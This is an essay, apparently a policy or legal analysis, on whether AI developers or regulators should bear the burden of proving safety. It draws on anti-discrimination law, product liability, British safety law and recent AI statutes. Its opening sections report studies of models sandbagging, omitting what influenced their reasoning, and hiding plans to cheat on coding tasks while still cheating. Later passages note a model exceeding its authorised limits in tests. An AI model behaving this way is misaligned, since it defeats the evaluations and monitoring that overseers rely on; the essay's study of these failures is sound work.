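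In early 2026 this problem kept an outside evaluator from reaching a conclusion. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Apollo Research found no clear signs of serious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought the results provided little evidence either way, and it gave no formal assessment. Under an affirmative safety rule, a developer that relied on those tests would not have met its burden.

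Tests can also miss an ability that a model has. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task did consistently bring out the hidden ability. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

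This result is encouraging for safety cases because a developer arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous needs to know the model's full ability, but does not have to prove whether the model was concealing it. However, the method requires a correct demonstration, which testers may not have for a task that no human can do.

Some developers also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but models may leave out what influenced them. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

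Training can make the reasoning still less useful. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often wrote out its plans to do so. When they penalised it heavily for stating these plans, it learned to leave them out but kept cheating. A developer that trains a model this way may therefore destroy some of the evidence it needs for its safety case.

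Most of these experiments used artificial settings, and none shows that a released model has concealed a catastrophic ability. They would not much help a regulator that had to prove a model was dangerous. They matter more when the developer has the burden of proof, because it then has to explain why its own tests do not have the same problems.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins et al. question both the argument for using safety cases in AI and how developers would write them. They point out that Buhl et al. and Clymer et al. justify the idea by citing its use in other safety-critical industries. But that history supports AI safety cases only if developers also adopt the methods those industries used. A developer that tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and writes up the results is using the term "safety case" without most of those methods.

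Feakins and colleagues give several examples of AI researchers departing from established practice. Some researchers would turn arguments from safety cases into fixed standards, although safety cases came into use partly because fixed standards were too rigid. Hilton and colleagues discuss a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Treating that stage separately could hide problems that arise from interactions between stages. On Feakins and colleagues' reading, Hilton and colleagues also imply that arguments about a company's safety culture are relevant only to less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite may be true, since a careful organisation matters more when its product is powerful and hard to understand.

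They also object to how AI researchers define hazards. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but engineers try to identify the source of a harm before they know how bad it could become. If a developer has accidentally trained a model to pursue the wrong goal, it makes little sense to ignore the fault until someone predicts that it will cause a catastrophe.

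Some AI safety researchers are sceptical of safety cases for other reasons. Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases make people reason worse, which he calls bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that these criticisms describe badly done safety cases, which engineers call "paper safety". A proper case, they say, stays under review for as long as the system is in use.

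This reply describes a good safety case, but it does not show that an AI company under commercial pressure would produce one. Established industries have not fully solved the problem either. Buhl and colleagues note that critics in those industries think safety cases can create false confidence because an adequate one is very difficult to write or review.

AI researchers have a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. Clymer and colleagues say that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. AI developers also have a good reason to rely more on testing than aircraft engineers do. An engineer can estimate from a wing's design how much weight it will bear, but a developer that removes material about biological weapons from its training data still has to test the model to find out whether this worked.

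The value of a safety case does not depend entirely on the method's history. Writing out an argument can expose a weak assumption even if the developer ignores everything else that safety engineers do. But a developer that defends safety cases on these grounds should not also claim the reputation of aviation safety. Feakins and colleagues are right that failing to find a problem is weak evidence of safety, and the rule of three roughly indicates how weak it is for rare harms.

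### Whether the burden only moves the problem

A sceptic might object that a duty to prove safety only moves the verification problem onto the developer. If nobody knows how to verify that a powerful model is safe, requiring the developer to do so does not create a method. The regulator must then judge whether the developer's argument is sound, which may be nearly as hard as verifying the model itself.

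The first part of this objection is correct, as Buhl and colleagues accept for very capable future systems. They add that developers and regulators need more capacity to review safety cases. Reviewing a case is sometimes easier than writing one. A regulator can quickly check whether 300,000 clean trials support a claimed bound, and can repeat a sample of the tests. But noticing a danger that the developer has left out may take as much imagination as writing the case.

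The objection is incomplete because moving the burden also moves the research to the developer, which has the model, the training data and the people who built it. An outsider has to work with whatever access it can get. The developer also has to pay for the research, and if it cannot sell the model without better methods, it has a strong commercial reason to find them.

More importantly, putting the burden of proof on the developer changes the default outcome while nobody knows how to verify safety. If nobody can determine whether a model is safe, it stays undeployed instead of going on sale. This raises the separate question of whether a burden that nobody can meet is a ban.

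A better version of the objection is that a developer that must persuade a regulator has a reason to look for persuasive evidence, and may stop looking once it has enough. This is close to Greenblatt's worry, and research on hiring tests gives some reason to take it seriously. Psychologists could observe job performance and spent decades studying how well the tests predicted it, yet their best-known estimate was more than twice the recent figure. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* points out that the same error distorted the supposed trade-off between choosing good workers and reducing disparities. Nothing suggests that the researchers were dishonest, but nobody identified the mistake for more than twenty years.

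AI developers have less time, no record of catastrophes to check their tests against, and a product to sell, so their errors could be harder to find. These problems are a reason to let independent reviewers access the model and run their own tests. They do little to justify making the regulator prove danger, since it would face the same scientific problem with less information.

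## Who must look for a less harmful alternative

An employer can prove that its hiring test is useful, and a developer can show that its model's risks are below the limit, even when a less harmful option is available. Under Title VII, the challenger has to find that option. This made some sense for written tests, because an applicant's lawyer could ask a psychologist which other tests were on the market. When the employer uses a machine-learning model, the less harmful option may be a model that nobody has built yet, so the rule makes less sense.

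### Equally accurate models that select different people

Suppose the warehouse company replaces its written test with a model that predicts which applicants will be good packers. One hundred men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each would be good at the job. The company trains two models:

| | Model A: men | Model A: women | Model B: men | Model B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good packers selected | 45 | 36 | 41 | 40 |
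| Poor packers selected | 15 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| Total selected | 60 | 42 | 52 | 50 |
| Mistakes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each model makes 40 mistakes about 200 people, so both are 80% accurate. Each selects 102 people, of whom 81 are good packers. The company has no obvious business reason to prefer either model, but the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.70 for Model A and 0.96 for Model B. Of the good packers, Model A rejects 14 women and 5 men, while Model B rejects 10 women and 9 men.

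Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, explain that it arises because the same number of mistakes can fall on many combinations of people. They treat two models as equally good if their performance differs by less than a small margin that suits the context. Small choices, such as which facts about applicants to include or how to fill in missing answers, can lead to different models. Developers already try many such choices to find the most accurate model, but if they compare only accuracy, they may choose Model A without noticing that Model B exists.

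Multiplicity is limited when a model makes very few mistakes, because there are few to redistribute. Such a model may have a large disparity that no equally accurate model could remove.

### The case for making the employer search

Black and colleagues argue that an employer can hardly call Model A "necessary" if it could have found Model B with reasonable effort. They would therefore make a reasonable search part of the employer's defence of business necessity. The employer is better placed to search than a rejected applicant because it has the data and technical staff and is already comparing models. The challenger could still propose an alternative at the third step if the employer's search had missed one.

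This proposal is easier on employers than the old *Lorillard* rule, under which they had to prove that no acceptable alternative existed. The US housing department left the search to challengers in 2013, partly because it did not want either side to have to prove a negative. A duty to make a reasonable search avoids that problem, because the employer only has to prove what it did. If the judge cannot tell whether a better model exists, an employer that searched reasonably can still win.

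Black and colleagues find some legal support for requiring employers to search for alternatives. The Uniform Guidelines made such a search part of validating a test, and in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) a federal appeals court treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. But the 1991 Act explicitly requires the challenger to demonstrate an alternative, and the EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines, so a court that wanted to impose this duty on employers would have to rely heavily on the word "necessity".

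A reasonable search would include collecting or estimating applicants' demographic data, measuring disparities before and after deployment, comparing alternatives, and recording why the search stopped. Black and colleagues would expect more effort when the disparity is larger. They would also require any change that pays for itself, such as collecting extra information when the gain in accuracy covers the cost. Some changes require no new data. In research on US tax data, a model had a smaller disparate impact when it predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether someone had cheated.

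The Office of Legal Counsel objects to an employer replacing a written test because of its racial effects, and would probably also object to an employer choosing Model B because of its racial effects. Black and colleagues reply that the employer is choosing a neutral rule for everyone and does not decide any individual's application by race.

### The search at Upstart

The best practical evidence comes from lending, where disparate-impact law follows much the same three steps. Upstart runs a lending platform whose model predicts whether borrowers will repay, partly from data about their education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that such data could disadvantage communities of colour. Upstart and the groups agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor, with help from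 statistical experts.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a search for a less harmful alternative. The monitor looked for groups whose approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's, a stricter test than the four-fifths rule. Only Black applicants fell below that line. The monitor then tried many combinations of the model's existing variables and adjusted its training settings. It found a model that it believed would probably have been a viable alternative with a smaller disparity. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use the same method on later versions.

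The two sides disagreed about how closely an alternative has to match the original model's performance. Upstart measures its model with a confidential error score, where lower is better. The monitor calculated that the average score had a standard error of 10 points, so it could easily move by that much on a new set of similar loans. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it deployed the model, and so treated an alternative within 10 points of the original as good enough.

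The monitor tested this reasoning on a simplified version of Upstart's model, trained on loans from before December 2018. A less discriminatory alternative scored 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. A model's advantage over a less discriminatory alternative during development may therefore largely disappear in use. However, the monitor had used later data, including the test loans, to decide which variables to remove, and this could have made the alternative look better than it was.

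According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but rejected this one. In a joint statement on the report, Upstart claimed that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". Upstart offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate its benefits.

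Upstart had a reasonable statistical point. When two models score the same batches of loans, a difficult batch tends to lower both scores, so the uncertainty in each score can overstate the uncertainty in the difference between them. If one model scores 9 points worse on every batch, it is reliably worse even if both scores vary by 50 points from batch to batch. Upstart compares models on the same batches for this reason, and typically requires an improvement of only 1 point before it replaces a model.

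But a reliable difference may be too small to matter to the business, and Upstart was in the best position to show what 9 points would cost. Under existing law, a challenger would have to show that the cost was acceptable. Relman Colfax warns that less discriminatory models "may rarely if ever be adopted" if companies can insist on exactly equal scores.

The monitor had Upstart's cooperation and access to its data, but Black and colleagues note that the work took "the better part of two years". A rejected borrower would have to go to court to get the same data, and the lender could replace the model before she finished. This is strong evidence against leaving the whole search to individual challengers. It also shows that outsiders can find alternatives if they have enough access.

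### How far a search can go

A company might reply that some disparity is the unavoidable price of accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this is mathematically true. They define a model's usefulness, *U*, as the share of good applicants it selects minus *λ* times the share of poor applicants it selects, where *λ* reflects the cost of choosing a poor applicant. If group 1 has a larger share of good applicants than group 2, an equally useful alternative with no disparity exists whenever the original model's usefulness is no greater than

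*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, *λn*₂/*n*₋) × (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of good and poor applicants, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the shares of good applicants in each group.

Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women would be good packers, and *λ* is 1. Then *U*\* is 1 − 1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.8. Because there are equal numbers of good and poor packers, this corresponds to 90% accuracy. So the company could not claim that its 80% accuracy made the gap mathematically unavoidable.

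The theorem assumes full knowledge of who would be a good packer, but a real model has only the applications, so the theorem does not guarantee that the company could build the alternative. Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. But with full information, a company can efficiently get very close to the smallest possible disparity, so the difficulty of finding the best model is a poor excuse for missing a much better one.

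Their experiments suggest that simple searches produce modest gains. They trained thousands of models on two standard datasets and repeatedly took random samples of up to 100 models. From each sample, they chose the model with the smallest disparity on one part of the data and tested it on another. On a dataset about income, this reduced the disparity by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, with no statistically significant loss of usefulness. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, retraining on resampled data reduced the disparity by about 1 point and slightly improved usefulness. For logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, it reduced the disparity by 1.7 points but made the model less useful. On a much smaller credit dataset, where the disparity was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

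The random forest that looked least discriminatory during the search was the least discriminatory on new data only about 37% of the time. A company searching in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that turns out to be fairer. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model could be evidence that the company refused an alternative, but Laufer and colleagues' result is a good reason to judge the company by what it knew at the time.

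### Whether challengers could search more cheaply

Challengers can also find an alternative too easily, because one that looks good on past data may not work on new applicants. Once an employer has used a model, a challenger who obtains the data can build a rule that memorises which past applicants were good and selects equal shares of each group from later applicants. Laufer and colleagues note that this rule would look perfect on the existing data but be useless for the next applicant. Developers normally detect this by testing a model on data they have held back, but a court has no such data. It would have to decide whether the challenger's model could reasonably be expected to work on new applicants.

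In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) proposes leaving the burden on challengers. Each side would build an algorithm, and the court would test both on representative data that neither side had seen. The side whose algorithm achieved the employer's goal while relying least on stand-ins for race or other protected characteristics would win. Fagan worries that an employer with a duty to search would stop too early, and that courts would struggle to judge whether the search had been reasonable.

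Hidden test data would be an improvement, whoever has the burden. But the challenger would still need training data and money to build a model. Fagan suggests that class actions, lawyers working for a share of the award, or philanthropists could cover the cost. He acknowledges, though, that arbitration agreements often prevent employees from bringing class actions.

A cheaper option is for the challenger to show that a better model should be possible, without building it. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose that the challenger train small models with different balances between accuracy and disparity, fit a curve to the best results, and use it to estimate what a model as large as the employer's could achieve. If the employer's model is far worse than the curve predicts, a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy should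 be possible.

The curve has seven constants, so the challenger might need as few as seven small models. She would also need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the employer's model and training dataset. This is much less than the full access that employers often refuse by citing trade secrecy.

So far this method is only promising. Cen and colleagues tested it on synthetic data. They traced the curves using 100 settings with three runs each, many more than seven models. The fitted curve matched the results well but imperfectly, and other curves also fitted. The experiment did not measure how often real auditors would succeed, and Cen and colleagues do not know whether courts would accept the estimate as proof. The challenger would still need the employer's cooperation or a court order to get the sample of data.

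These proposals are compatible. The employer could have a duty to search before deployment, and the challenger could use hidden test data or a fitted curve to check whether the employer had searched properly. Fagan worries that employers will stop searching early, and this arrangement would address that better than leaving the whole search to the challenger, who has less data.

### Less dangerous ways to release a frontier model

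For a frontier model, the closest counterpart to a less discriminatory alternative is another way of releasing the model that provides most of the same benefits with less risk. This comparison is an inference from the two rules, and the options are less alike than two hiring models are:

| Option | How it might reduce risk | What it might cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | The system blocks more dangerous requests | It also blocks some legitimate work |
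| Restricted access | Only vetted customers can use dangerous functions | Other people with good reasons to use them cannot |
| Staged release | Problems appear while few people use the model | Revenue and benefits arrive later |
| A less capable version | The model lacks some dangerous knowledge or skills | It may also lose related skills that are useful |
| No release | Customers cannot misuse the model | The public gets no benefit from it |

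"No release" is not really comparable to the other alternatives. Under Title VII, an alternative has to serve the employer's purpose, so a court would not count hiring nobody as an alternative for the warehouse company. For a frontier model, no release is already the default outcome, so the useful question is which form of release would be safest.

Two releases in 2026 show that developers can choose a less harmful alternative without training a new model from scratch. OpenAI restricted the advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model had reached its Critical threshold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

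A frontier developer cannot search for less harmful alternatives in the way that Black and colleagues recommend for hiring models. A company can train hundreds of small hiring models and compare them, but a frontier training run costs far too much to repeat hundreds of times. Varying the safeguards, the customers or the speed of release is much cheaper. A frontier developer would therefore mostly compare different ways of deploying one model, although it should consider decisions about training data earlier.

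Existing releases could also help a regulator. Cen and colleagues note that a challenger could point to a competitor's product that is equally effective and less discriminatory. Similarly, if a developer planned to give every customer advanced hacking tools, a regulator could ask why it could not restrict them as OpenAI did. OpenAI's release would make it hard for another developer to claim that restrictions are commercially impossible, though it does not prove that OpenAI's restrictions work well enough.

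The dispute at Upstart would probably recur with frontier models and be harder to resolve. Upstart and its monitor disagreed about how much an error score could worsen, but they agreed on which score to use. No single score measures what people lose when a developer restricts a frontier model. An office worker may never notice that Astra's advanced cyber functions are missing, while a security researcher without special access may lose the main reason to use Astra. Restricting a defensive tool can also leave software flaws unfixed, so the option with the fewest opportunities for misuse is not always the safest overall.

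Comparing two options, though, can take far fewer trials than proving that either is safe. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get past each of two sets of safeguards, and succeed 40 times against one and 10 times against the other. The difference is about 4.3 standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. These 2,000 attempts are enough to show that one set works better under the test conditions, whereas establishing a very low failure rate takes the 300,000 trials without a failure. A developer that cannot measure its absolute risk may still be able to show that it chose the better safeguards.

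### Defective products and reasonable precautions

US product liability law already includes a test of alternatives for dangerous products. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts follow, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person generally has to prove this. Someone who loses a finger to a saw, for example, might argue that the manufacturer should have fitted a guard.

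The plaintiff does not have to build the safer saw, because an expert can testify that the manufacturer could practically have adopted the safer design when it sold the saw. This supports Cen and colleagues' idea that a challenger should be able to show that a better model is feasible without training it. Under the *Restatement*, an alternative also fails if it would have introduced equal or greater dangers of another kind. Relman Colfax applied a similar condition at Upstart, where it would not recommend a model that helped Black applicants but created a new significant disparity for another protected group.

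California shifts more of the burden to the manufacturer. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account the feasibility and cost of a safer design. The court reasoned that manufacturers know most about the technical evidence, which is also Black and colleagues' main reason for making companies search for less harmful alternatives.

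Both versions could encourage an AI developer to consider safer designs in advance, but nobody could bring a claim until the model had hurt someone. Courts would also have to decide whether a particular AI model is a "product".

The British duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" applies before anyone is injured. The test for weighing precautions comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown that the burden of supporting the road would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

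Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a company that faces prosecution for failing to do what was reasonably practicable has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The company therefore has both the duty to look for precautions and the burden of justifying the ones it rejected:

| Rule | Who has to address alternatives | Who loses if it is unclear whether a reasonable alternative existed |
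|---|---|---|
| Title VII, third step | The challenger | The challenger |
| US product design, under the *Restatement* | The injured person | The injured person |
| British safety law | The company | The company |
| Safety case with only a fixed limit | Nobody | The question does not arise |

### Whether meeting the limit should be enough

A developer can meet a fixed limit without looking for a safer option, because its safety case only has to compare one planned release with the limit. Suppose the limit on the risk of a biological catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. Under the developer's plan, every customer can ask detailed questions about dangerous viruses, and the risk is 0.9 in 100,000. If the developer checked the identity and purpose of anyone asking them, the risk would fall to 0.1 in 100,000. Both plans meet the limit, so the developer is free to choose the first even if the checks would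 cost very little.

The British rule would require comparing the cost of the checks with their benefit. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. Reducing its probability by 0.8 in 100,000 would prevent 80 deaths on average. If the regulator valued preventing each death at £2 million, the benefit would be £160 million. If it considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeded ten times the benefit, the developer would have to introduce the checks unless they cost more than £1.6 billion.

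The answer depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If it would kill 10,000 people, the same calculation would justify spending only £1.6 million. The numbers are also much less certain for AI than for a mine, where engineers know how often roofs collapse. But the developer has to estimate the original risk anyway to claim that it is below the limit.

The main argument against adding this step is that a developer can always imagine one more safeguard, so a regulator could delay a useful model indefinitely. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has a partial solution. It divides risks into three bands. It treats the highest as unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances, and requires companies to reduce those in the middle as far as reasonably practicable. It usually does not press for further action below a level it calls "broadly acceptable",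 roughly a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of death for an individual. An AI regulator could also set a level of risk below which developers may normally stop looking for a less harmful alternative.

It could also limit the search to a short list, such as stronger safeguards, narrower access, slower release and precautions other developers already use. The developer would have to explain why it rejected each one, and outsiders could suggest others. This resembles Black and colleagues' duty of reasonable search, because the developer would not have to prove that no safer release was possible. A developer might still compare its plan only with options it had designed to look bad, so the reviewer would need to see the test results and be free to propose alternatives of its own.

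With those restrictions, a safety case should compare alternatives. The developer already tests different safeguards and decides who gets access, so recording and justifying those choices would add fairly little work. The comparison would also provide some protection if the developer had underestimated the absolute risk, because the developer would at least have taken the reasonable precautions.

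The comparison with alternatives should not replace the fixed limit on risk. A hiring model can be the least discriminatory one available and still reject many good applicants from one group, and Title VII may allow the employer to use it. The safest practical way to release a frontier model might still carry a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. In that case the developer should not deploy the model, however thoroughly it has searched for a safer option.

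## Where existing and proposed AI rules put the burden

US law does not yet require a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Someone harmed by the model can sue afterwards, but has to prove that the developer is legally responsible. Recent state laws also require developers to publish safety plans, and the European Union can intervene once a model is on the market. Only some proposals would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

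### California's duty to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These duties depend on the size of the model and the company, so they apply even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

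*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and decides whether to deploy. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

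SB 53 imposes something close to a burden of production, because the developer does not have to convince anyone. Suppose a developer reports that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and that its safeguards stop only half of the dangerous requests. The developer could still release the model if its own framework allowed it, because SB 53 sets no limit on risk.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which can turn a promise into a legal duty. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published partly to comply with the law, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If OpenAI broke that commitment, California's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation. But the Attorney General would ordinarily have to prove the violation, and OpenAI decides what level of risk is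 acceptable. A developer also has a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to violate. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. The maximum fine for one violation is only $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million.

California's law shifts the burden of persuasion in lawsuits by safety staff who claim that a developer punished them for reporting a danger. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than more likely than not, that it would have acted the same way without the report. If a judge thinks it 60% likely that the developer would have fired an engineer anyway for missing deadlines, the developer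 should lose. This standard is stricter than the one at Title VII's second step, but California requires no comparable proof when a developer releases a model.

The legislature chose this approach deliberately. A California Legislature analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early draft of SB 1047 contained the "positive safety determination" that prompted some of the first work on AI safety cases. The vetoed version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

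California may go further. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency responses, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same publication duties from 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

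One provision of the RAISE Act resembles a licence, except that a large developer only has to register and does not have to show anything about its model's safety. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, the developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

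The legislature originally passed a stricter bill that prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text scaled back developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry, as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Even the stricter bill would not have amounted to affirmative safety, because the state would presumably have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable.

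Enforcement may still matter. In November 2026 the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, created a unit to lead it, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Specialists could more easily notice when a developer's published assessment leaves something out, but they will enforce the duties in the act, which do not include proving that a model is safe.

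Illinois adds an outside check with SB 315, signed by Governor JB Pritzker in July 2026, which requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to adopt a framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

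The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could follow it, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. The auditor's independence may also be limited. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, policy researcher Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) discusses a similar audit requirement in a federal proposal. Khan points out that the developer hires and pays the auditor, and that there is not yet a meaningful pool of qualified auditors.

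Only the state's attorney general can enforce each of these three laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Unlike a rejected job applicant under Title VII, a member of the public who thinks a developer's safety report is inadequate cannot sue under these laws.

### Federal bills that would make the government prove danger

Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a model, but mostly after it had found evidence of serious danger.

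Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

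The Commerce Department would be the party seeking relief, so under the ordinary rule it would bear the burden of persuasion. If the judge could not decide whether the model was dangerous, the developer could keep offering it. This appears much narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June 2026. Khan describes that framework as a testing system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed.

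The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without first going to a judge. The Secretary would have to find that the model presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The word "imminent" could exclude many serious dangers, as it could when a private party requests a preventive court order.

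Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident would have to involve a system that the company offers to others and occur outside structured testing. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. That attack might not have qualified, because it began in one of OpenAI's internal tests and used an unreleased model.

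None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors was rewriting the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The new version would reportedly override only weaker state laws. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, so the state duties to publish and report may not last in their present form.

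### Release first, intervention later in the EU

The EU AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, meaning the possibility of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and can rebut the presumption by persuading the Commission that its model is an exception. The outcome determines only whether extra duties apply, so a developer that fails can still release the model.

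The extra duties include testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties, and it comes closer to requiring a safety case. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter commits to proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why, but it does not have to wait for the office to agree before proceeding. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows this approach and requires a written justification that identifies foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An outsider can later check whether those conditions have arisen.

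Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can require measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% would be $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

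In the EU, a developer may therefore release a model by default. But the Commission can act before anyone is hurt, and it may not always have to prove that the model is dangerous. A developer that failed to assess a serious risk would have broken the law even if the model turned out to be harmless. Missing evidence would then count against the developer, as it does under affirmative safety.

### When the company is the judge

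Some company policies are stricter on paper than any of these laws. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop developing systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. That month, OpenAI also took the position that safety cases should come before it continued frontier reinforcement-learning runs. The duty to justify would then start during training, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, and would cover dangers that arise before release, such as an agent attacking another company during a test.

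Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI acted without a regulator proving that the model would hurt anyone, which is how an affirmative safety rule should work.

However, OpenAI judged the evidence itself, as it had with GPT-6 Astra. It could have released the newer model in October if it had found the same test results acceptable, and it could release the model later without persuading an outsider.

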